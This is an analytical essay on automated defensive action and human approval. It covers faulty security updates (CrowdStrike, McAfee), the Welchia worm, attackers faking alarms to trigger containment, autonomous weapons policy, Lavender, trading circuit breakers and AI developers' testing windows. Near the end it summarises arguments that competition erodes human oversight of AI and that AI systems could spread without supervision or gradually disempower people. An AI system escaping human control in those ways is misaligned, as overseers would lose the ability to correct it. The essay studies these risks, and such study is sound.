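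CrowdStrike customers can add their own delay of up to 72 hours after general release, according to the technical documentation page *default_content_update_policy*. They can also pause most kinds of content or pin it to a fixed version. The page's sample settings have no delay for rapid response content and 24 hours for system-critical content. Meyers said that CrowdStrike cannot override a customer's choice, even for an urgent threat, and warned that customers who wait go without the latest threat information.

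A 24-hour delay does harm only if an attacker uses the new technique against that customer during those hours and the sensor's existing protections miss it. The sensor keeps working with its previous rules during the delay, so the risk is smaller than the average breakout time of 29 minutes may suggest.

Meyers's figures allow a rough estimate of whether releasing each update to all customers at once was worth it. At 11 updates a day for ten years, CrowdStrike had sent out about 40,000, and Meyers knew of no earlier failure of this kind. The $5.4 billion loss therefore averages about $135,000 per update. Immediate release would be worth it only if, compared with staged release, it prevented more than that amount of damage per update across all customers. Preventing one $5 million ransomware attack every three or four days would be enough.

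That is a lot to expect from a head start of a few hours, though not absurd with tens of thousands of customers. The estimate is also uncertain, because it bases a failure rate on a single failure and the $5.4 billion leaves out most of the victims. Staging would not have prevented all of the loss either.

A security company that slows down alone may lose customers to a faster rival. Microsoft has reduced that pressure by setting a common rule. *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) requires companies in Microsoft's security partner program to release updates gradually and monitor the results. Microsoft also staggers its own Defender updates and suggests that customers update less valuable machines first.

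### McAfee and the missing system file

Staged release was in use before 2024. At the hearing, Representative Eric Swalwell recalled that the security company Symantec had crashed customers' computers with a faulty update in 2007. Symantec then began releasing updates in stages and built a way to return a machine automatically to a working state. Swalwell asked whether CrowdStrike had considered that case when it designed its own process.

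McAfee, another antivirus company, had a similar failure on 21 April 2010. Its daily update contained a signature, which is a pattern for recognizing a particular piece of malware. The signature also matched svchost.exe, a legitimate file that Windows uses to run many basic services. On computers with a common version of Windows XP, the antivirus program quarantined or deleted the file. Those machines lost their network connections and restarted repeatedly.

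Unlike the CrowdStrike crash, the McAfee incident was caused by a fully autonomous response. Blocking one file on one machine usually does little harm, but McAfee's program removed a file that Windows needed from every affected computer at about the same time.

McAfee withdrew the update within hours, but computers without a network connection could not download the fix, so technicians had to restore the file by hand. Some hospitals in Rhode Island postponed elective surgery and turned away emergency patients without serious injuries. Police in Kentucky had to switch off the computers in their patrol cars. McAfee said the update affected less than 0.5% of its business customers and blamed a recent change to its testing. George Kurtz, McAfee's chief technology officer at the time, later co-founded CrowdStrike and was running it in 2024.

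A person asked to approve the deletion of svchost.exe might well have recognized the name and refused. A list of files that the software must never delete would also have prevented the deletion, without slowing the software's response. McAfee promised such a safeguard afterwards.

### Welchia, the worm that installed patches

Welchia went further than either company's software, because it acted on machines whose owners had never agreed to it. In August 2003, a worm called Blaster was spreading through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched a month earlier. A week after Blaster appeared, an unknown author released Welchia, which broke in through the same flaw. It deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch, installed it and restarted the computer. It then used that computer to look for others. It was programmed to remove itself in 2004.

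Welchia's search for computers to infect did most of the damage. Before attacking an address, Welchia sent it a short message to see whether a computer was there. If 1,000 infected computers on a company's network each send 100 of these messages a second, the network has to carry 100,000 a second, and ordinary traffic slows or stops. Welchia disrupted Air Canada's check-in and parts of the US Navy's internal network, and in September it interrupted the State Department's system for checking visa applicants.

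Each copy of the worm removed the malware and closed the hole, roughly as a careful administrator would have done. The harm came from thousands of copies acting at once, with no limit on their number. Nobody could stop them centrally because the worm's author had kept no means of control. An administrator could have patched the same computers overnight in batches and checked that each batch restarted.

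### The outages of November 2026

Recent outages have renewed worry about hasty patching. The Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes a week of failures at large companies and government agencies. The government and most of the companies say there is no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the failures. Only one of the stated causes involves patches for flaws that AI may have found.

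| Date | Organization | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | A failed server upgrade, traced to a hidden defect in a network fix |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | A malfunction in its network |
| 16 November | United Airlines | A system outage, with no further cause given |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug affecting internal hardware |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
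| 17 November | Marriott | An unspecified technical issue |
| 17 November | National Security Agency | Maintenance, which officials tied to security patches |

The NSA's outage affected the internal network that its staff use for classified communication. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the patching that followed October's alert about flaws in PHP. Clayton said some systems did "not come back up" as expected. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several other sources for the same explanation. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the disruption lasted three days, though people familiar with the situation said that intelligence work continued.

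The link to AI is less certain. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that AI helped find the PHP flaws. But Matishak (2026) wrote in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, published on the outage's second day, that it was unknown whether AI or people had found the flaw in question.

The outage is also weak evidence against autonomous patching, because people seem to have planned the work. The NSA called it scheduled routine maintenance, and no account mentions software installing the patches on its own. PHP's maintainers had released the patches 27 days earlier, so the agency had some time to test them, but human approval evidently doesn't guarantee that a system will restart.

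Microsoft's outage shows a weakness of staged release. The company had begun deploying its network fix over the summer, but a defect in the fix caused no outage until a server upgrade in November. Watching each group of machines for an hour, or even a week, catches only the faults that appear in that time. Microsoft said the outage did not stem from AI or agents, but did not disclose what the network fix was for.

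### Alarms that attackers set off on purpose

The faults described so far were accidents, but an attacker can cause a wrong response deliberately by faking the signs that the software reacts to. The attacker doesn't need to break into the target, because the defender's software does the damage. For example, locking an account after repeated failed logins keeps out someone guessing the password, but an attacker can enter wrong passwords on purpose to lock out the owner.

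Precision measured in normal times is a poor guide to how defense software will perform when an attacker provokes mistakes. Suppose a company's software isolates 100 machines a month, one of them by mistake, for a precision of 99%. If an attacker provokes 20 more mistaken isolations, 21 of the 120 are mistakes and precision falls to 82.5%. The attacker can also pick the targets, so the 20 may include the machines the company most needs.

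Repeated false alarms can also weaken a company's defenses. If its laptops keep going offline for no reason, the company may switch off automatic isolation, which leaves it exposed when a real attack comes.

Designers can require at least one sign that an outsider can't easily fake, such as malicious code actually running on the machine. They can also limit how many machines the software may isolate in an hour and require a person's approval beyond that. But an attacker who knows of the limit can use it up with false alarms and then attack while the software waits for approval. The limit therefore works only if somebody is available to respond and treats the burst of isolations as suspicious in itself.

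### What waiting has cost

Preventing software from acting automatically can be expensive too. In November 2013, attackers installed malware on the checkout systems of Target, a US retailer, to steal card numbers. Target had recently bought a detection product from FireEye that could delete malware automatically, but Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2014 that Target's security team had turned this function off. The product raised alerts on 30 November, and a monitoring team in Bangalore passed them to headquarters in Minneapolis, where nobody acted on them. On 2 December the attackers began copying data out, and eventually took 40 million card numbers. Target later put its costs at $292 million before insurance.

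Automatic deletion might have prevented much of this. A person might have too, since two days passed between the first alert and the start of the theft. Target's team had a defensible reason to want a person to decide, given what McAfee's software had deleted three years earlier. But turning off automatic deletion made sense only if someone was going to act on the alerts.

Slow patching did even more harm at Equifax, a US credit bureau. On 8 March 2017, the US government warned of a serious flaw in Apache Struts, software that Equifax used on its websites. Equifax told its staff to install the patch within 48 hours, but nobody installed it on an old system that consumers used to dispute their credit records. Attackers got in through that system on 13 May, 66 days after the warning, and stayed until the end of July. They took personal data on about 147 million people. In 2019, Equifax agreed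 to a settlement of at least $575 million.

Software that patched every system automatically might have saved Equifax, if it had detected the old system. The company would also have been safe if it had tested the patch for two weeks and then installed it everywhere. Most of the 66 days were lost to a mistake rather than to reviewing the patch, so the case supports checking that patches are installed more than it supports installing them without review. Two weeks of testing would be far too long for the flaws that attackers now exploit within a day of disclosure.

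News coverage makes it hard to judge which kind of mistake does more damage overall. The CrowdStrike outage visibly disrupted airports, and breaches as large as Target's and Equifax's also make headlines. An attack that software stops after four encrypted files gets no coverage unless the vendor publicizes it to advertise its product. The smallest mistakes go almost entirely unrecorded, because a company that wrongly isolates its own server for an hour usually doesn't have to tell anyone.

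## How cyber defense compares with weapons and with commercial AI

Any inference from cyber defense to other fields has to allow for differences in whether a mistake can be reversed and who it harms. A company that isolates its own server by mistake pays for the outage and usually has the server back within a day. A missile fired at the wrong aircraft can't be recalled, and it kills people other than those who fired it. The table divides commerce into automated trading and AI development because the two have little in common apart from competition.

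| | Cyber defense | Weapons | Automated trading | AI development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies the pressure | Intruders, and rival security vendors | The enemy, and commanders who want more strikes | Other traders | Rival developers |
| Time to decide | Seconds to months | Seconds against a missile, often days for a planned strike | Microseconds to seconds | Weeks or months per model |
| Can errors be undone? | Usually for a laptop, less so for a server | No, if people die | Exchanges can cancel some trades | A company can withdraw an online model, but not one people have downloaded |
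| Who bears their cost | Mostly the organization that acts | Mostly people near the target | The firm that errs, and others trading at the time | Users and the public, as well as the developer |
| How often results test decisions | Daily | Rarely in peace, unreliably in war | Constantly | Often for everyday errors, almost never for catastrophic ones |
| Who can bind all competitors | Nobody can bind attackers; Microsoft can bind vendors that build on Windows | Nobody, unless states agree | Exchanges and regulators | Governments, each in its own territory |

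### What the Pentagon requires of autonomous weapons

The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an article about the earlier version from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the phrase "human in the loop" had never appeared in Pentagon policy.

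For most autonomous weapons, senior officials exercise some of that judgment in advance. Three must approve a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces use it. They check, for example, that it will attack only within the time and area its commander intended, and will otherwise stop or ask an operator. A later version with substantially different software, targets or surroundings needs both approvals again. This resembles a pre-authorized response, but the renewal rule is stricter than most companies have.

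The directive waives the senior review for supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed vehicle against "time-critical or saturation attacks", as long as they fire at equipment and not at people. If an anti-ship missile flying at 300 meters a second comes over the horizon 24 kilometers away, the crew has 80 seconds to respond. If ten missiles arrive together, nobody can carefully approve ten separate shots in that time. The operator must still be able to stop the weapon before it does unacceptable damage.

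Even when a person approves the shot, that may not prevent a mistake. In March 2003, a US Patriot battery near the Iraqi border shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both airmen. The battery's software had classified the jet as an incoming missile, and the crew had about a minute to decide, according to the British inquiry. If a security team wrongly isolates a laptop after a similarly quick decision, it can release the laptop a minute later.

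The directive does not apply to autonomous cyberspace capabilities, and neither did the 2012 version. Automatic containment on the Pentagon's own computers would probably fall outside it anyway, because the directive covers only weapon systems. The exclusion matters for software that attacks other people's machines, such as the counterattack function of MonsterMind. Nayak and colleagues describe a wider gap, in which rules for online platforms do not cover states, and the law of war does but has no forum that can enforce it. They scored eleven state cyber operations for human control, using weights they chose themselves, and none came near the level they would require. One case is NotPetya, malware that caused an estimated $10 billion of damage in 65 countries in 2017 and for which no state has had to answer.

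Outsiders can't easily check how strictly the Pentagon applies the directive. Before the 2023 revision, FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reported that no part of the department had ever triggered the full review. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the department still stayed quiet about its reviews after the revision. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report and explain any waiver within 30 days, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the directive binds only the Defense Department, so it does not cover the CIA, which has also used armed drones.

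Speed pressure affects the directive itself. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that some senior military leaders have argued the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes this as the policy's first fixed revision cycle, with the stated purpose of keeping pace with AI. A newer version may therefore have replaced parts of the 2023 text. US Senator Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or curtailed commanders' judgment.

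Congress has moved partly the other way. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defense bill that would put the human-judgment rule into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require a way for operators to intervene, records of how software selected each target, and a central store of data on failures and near misses. Armed forces have much less experience of their automatic systems' mistakes than a large security vendor has, and the data store would help with this. But the draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

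### How tempo can hollow out review

Lavender is a program that the Israeli military has used in Gaza to identify suspected militants. The Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on it in April 2024, relying on six unnamed intelligence officers. According to these officers, the program marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war, and had been right about 90% of the time in a sample check. They said officers often spent only about 20 seconds on a target before authorizing a strike, mostly to confirm that the person was a man.

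The Israeli military disputes this account. It says the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts must examine each target independently.

If the officers are right, a person approved every strike, but the approval prevented few mistakes. The Cipher Brief essay describes what these reviewers did as signing off. It considers cyber the easier case because errors there endanger fewer lives. It also argues that if operators can't verify a decision, more of the responsibility belongs to the developers, testers and commanders who decided what the system could do.

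The officers in this case described pressure from above to produce more targets. No incoming attack set the time limit, and many of the strikes hit people in their homes. Fifty people working eight hours a day could have checked 37,000 names in about a month, spending 20 minutes on each. Some targets would have moved in that time, which would have been a military setback, but of a different kind from failing to stop a missile. Security teams face similar pressure, and skip alerts because a hundred arrive in a day, even when no single alert needs an answer within seconds.

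Lavender also had a lower standard of accuracy than Microsoft sets for isolating a workstation. An error rate of 10% across the whole list would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked. The two accuracy figures come from different kinds of checks, but Lavender's standard should have been the higher one because its mistakes could do more harm.

### Scharre on cyberspace and flash war

Paul Scharre led the Pentagon working group that drafted the 2012 directive. In *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons, he explains that the group left out cyberspace for bureaucratic reasons. Getting a policy on autonomy through the Pentagon was already hard, and including cyber operations would have meant winning over many more offices. So the exclusion is not evidence that the drafters thought autonomous cyber weapons were safe.

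Scharre's chapter on cyberspace covers both the Cyber Grand Challenge and Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and came to light in 2010. The centrifuges' control computers had no internet connection, so Stuxnet's makers could not count on directing it once it was inside and had to write the conditions for an attack into the code. The limits on spreading failed, and Stuxnet reached many computers elsewhere. The limits on damage largely worked, because the sabotage routine ran only where Stuxnet detected the specific equipment it was designed to attack.

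Scharre's greater concern is that two sides' automatic systems, each following its instructions, could together escalate a conflict before anyone can stop them. He calls this danger a "flash war", after the 2010 stock market flash crash. A stock exchange can halt trading for everyone, but no one has the authority to halt both sides in a war, and a side that pauses alone may be attacked while it waits.

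States have not agreed on legal rules for autonomous weapons. In November 2026, a conference on the UN convention that restricts certain conventional weapons ended with a promise of more talks. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept even the word "negotiate" in the final report.

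A cyber defender can isolate a computer, which stops the contest on that machine for both sides. The armies Scharre describes have no such way to pause. A defender who strikes back on someone else's network can't pause the contest this way either, and is much closer to Scharre's flash war.

### Circuit breakers in automated trading

Trading firms long ago stopped asking people to approve each order. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several percent within minutes and then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. A joint report that year by the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, traced the fall to an already volatile market and one large automated sale of 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion.

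The seller had set its program to keep pace with the volume of trading, with no limit on price or time. As the market became busier, the program sold faster, and it finished in 20 minutes. Earlier that year, the same seller had taken more than five hours to complete a sale of that size, using both manual trading and programs that factored in price and time.

High-frequency trading programs bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Then an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds. Buyers returned when trading resumed, and the futures price began to recover. Five seconds was too short for anyone to review the market, but the pause helped because it applied to every trader at once, so waiting put no firm at a disadvantage.

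Some economists think the report gave too much weight to that one sale. US prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a British trader who had placed large orders that day without intending to fill them. He pleaded guilty in 2016. His fake orders triggered responses from other firms' programs, much as a faked sign of intrusion triggers containment software.

The United States had introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987, but the 2010 fall was not deep enough to trigger them. Regulators later tightened them, and since 2013 a 7% fall in the S&P 500 has halted share trading for 15 minutes, except late in the day. Larger falls trigger further halts. Regulators also added limits on sudden price moves in single shares. The market-wide halt took effect four times in March 2020. In 2010, exchanges also canceled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, which no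 single firm could have done.

Firms still have to control their own programs. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed new software incorrectly and lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes of trading. According to the SEC, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Knight's loss came from small mistakes repeated across millions of orders, just as the harm in the McAfee case came from deleting one file on a great many computers. A firm that considers only the harm from a single action will remove human approval too readily.

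### Safety checks at AI developers

Staff at an AI developer decide whether to release a model rather than approving each of its answers, and speed pressure affects how long they test it first. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers just days to assess its newest models, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. Even if so, shorter testing leaves less time to find problems that nobody wrote a test for.

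OpenAI has also written competition into its policy on severe risks. The April 2025 version of this policy, the Preparedness Framework, allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. These conditions make it harder to use a rival as an excuse, but the least careful developer can still influence what the others do.

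Checks have also become longer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei wants a law that would require every leading developer to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

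A legally required wait, like a circuit breaker, removes the disadvantage of pausing alone, at least among developers under the same law. It is harder to enforce, because an exchange knows whether anyone is trading, while a government would have to find out whether a company was using a model internally. A wait also does little by itself. A short delay could protect a CrowdStrike customer only because other customers' machines failed first. When a developer keeps a new model in-house, no customers use it first and reveal its faults, so the developer's own staff or outside evaluators must test it during the wait.

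The closest parallel in cyber defense is therefore a security vendor's update, not the isolation of a laptop. One company's decision affects millions of people, most of whom had no part in it. CrowdStrike returned to staged release for all its updates only after the 2024 outage.

### The claim that competition erodes oversight

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside argue in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that if one army or company gains by handing decisions to AI, its rivals have to do the same or fall behind. Each step may be reasonable for whoever takes it, but everyone ends up with less human control than they wanted. Their proposed remedies include human oversight of important decisions, international agreements and better AI for cyber defense.

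In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks adds an evolutionary argument. AI systems vary, people copy the successful ones, and some have traits that make them more likely to be copied. Where competition is fierce, systems that act without waiting for people would spread even if most developers preferred caution.

Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that AI development is more like dog breeding than evolution in the wild, because people choose which systems to keep and can choose obedient ones, even in a ruthless market. Boudry and Friederich accept that the danger would be grave if AI systems began to reproduce and compete without human supervision. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, is closer to Hendrycks's view. It argues that people could lose influence step by step as companies and governments come to need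 them less, without any AI system seizing power.

Both sides of this debate need to know how large an advantage dropping oversight gives. Suppose two groups of firms start at the same size, and only one requires human approval. If the group without it grows one percentage point faster each year, it will take about 70 years to become twice as large as the other. If it grows 50 percentage points faster, it will take less than two years.

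Among organizations that defend their own networks, the competitive advantage of speed looks small. Banks don't compete mainly on how fast they isolate laptops, and even a terrible breach seldom destroys a large company; Target and Equifax are both still in business. Security vendors compete on speed much more directly, and they choose their products' default settings. The claim by Hendrycks and colleagues should therefore fit vendors better than their customers, and to some extent it does. Microsoft has repeatedly expanded what Defender does without human approval, while its customers' stated policies, judging by surveys, have changed little.

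### Two readings of the cyber case

Cyber defenders no longer require human approval to block files, but they mostly still require it to patch servers. Speed pressure may lead them to drop approval only where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed. Or they may drop it for riskier actions too, once attacks speed up or the tools improve.

| What changes | If approval goes only where errors are cheap | If approval is only waiting to go | What has happened so far |
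|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks get faster | People still approve costly actions | Software takes those over too | Average breakout time fell from about 48 minutes to 29 in a year; fully automated response did not become more common |
| Tools get more precise | Little change for costly actions | Software moves on to the next action | Microsoft automated file removal, then blocked accounts, then isolated workstations, but not servers |
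| An automatic action causes a disaster | Checks return and stay | Checks return and then fade | CrowdStrike slowed its rollouts and still tests and stages its rules |

The first reading fits these facts slightly better, but the facts cover only a few years, and AI agents that complete an intrusion in minutes became common only recently. The middle row fits both readings because Microsoft's list has grown in order of cost and has kept growing.

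The readings also overlap, because better tools make errors less harmful. Microsoft made automatic file removal the default after adding a way to undo it. If a company could restore any server within a minute, isolating one by mistake would do little harm, and both readings would predict that software would take over. They differ on a company that lets software isolate servers while recovery still takes hours.

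Such a company could exist under the earlier cost condition. If precision rose from 99% to 99.99%, stopping the $1 million production line at once would pay when waiting would cost more than $100, instead of about $10,100. A firm that trusted the 99.99% figure would drop approval even for the production line, so the high cost of stopping it is not enough on its own to keep approval in place permanently.

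The firm would first have to know that the precision was 99.99%. If software takes n actions and every one is correct, we can say with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below about 3/n. Supporting a claim of 99% therefore takes about 300 correct actions in a row, and supporting 99.99% takes about 30,000. Microsoft could collect records of 30,000 laptop isolations from its customers, but no factory has stopped its production line 30,000 times because of suspected intruders, and records from other factories may not apply to it. Even a long record can become useless if an attacker learns to fake the warning signs.

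Software can earn trust through many small decisions whose results people check. It has few chances to build that record when the decision is to shut down a power plant or choose whom to bomb. This lack of evidence is a better reason to require human approval for rare, high-stakes actions than the harm an error could do is. A careful institution would therefore keep requiring approval for a long time, even with very good tools. An institution under pressure might drop the requirement without evidence that the software can be trusted, or keep it but stop reviewing the decisions, as officers said happened in Gaza.

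### Who pays for a mistake

Cyber defense is probably a flattering example, because the defender usually pays for its own false alarms. A company that isolates the wrong server hears from its own staff within minutes, loses its own revenue and has every reason to bring back the approval step. The condition for acting at once can include this. Let s be the share of C, the cost of a wrong action, that falls on whoever decides, and a the share of L, the extra loss from waiting. The decision maker gains by acting at once when

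p × a × L > (1 − p) × s × C.

The table applies this to the production line at 90% precision (p = 0.9). Each row after the first changes one share.

| Who decides | a | s | Acts at once when L exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bears all the costs | 1 | 1 | $111,000 |
| Bears only half of the attack's damage | 0.5 | 1 | $222,000 |
| Bears only a tenth of the mistake's cost | 1 | 0.1 | $11,100 |

The second row describes many companies that hold other people's data. The people whose data Equifax lost could not recover all their losses from it. Such companies have too little reason to act quickly, so some of the human approval that remains in cyber defense may reflect indifference to customers rather than care. The third row describes a company that sells a product whose failures mostly hurt others. It gains from being first and will skip a check that would be worth keeping if it had to pay for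 the harm. Nobody should put a dollar value on the people wrongly marked by Lavender, but the military faced similar pressure because it wanted more strikes and did not suffer most of the consequences of wrong ones.

Security vendors also belong in the third row. CrowdStrike's customers bore most of the cost of its faulty update, and the company changed its practices when the failure became so visible that Congress summoned one of its executives. A developer whose model gives bad advice over a long period, or an army that misidentifies people in a place few reporters can reach, may never face comparable scrutiny.

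Regulators can use fines to make companies pay for their mistakes. The SEC fined Knight Capital $12 million in 2013 for failing to control its access to the market, but Knight had already lost $460 million through its own mistake. If a company's mistakes cost it almost nothing, a penalty would have to provide nearly all of the financial incentive to prevent them that Knight's trading loss did.
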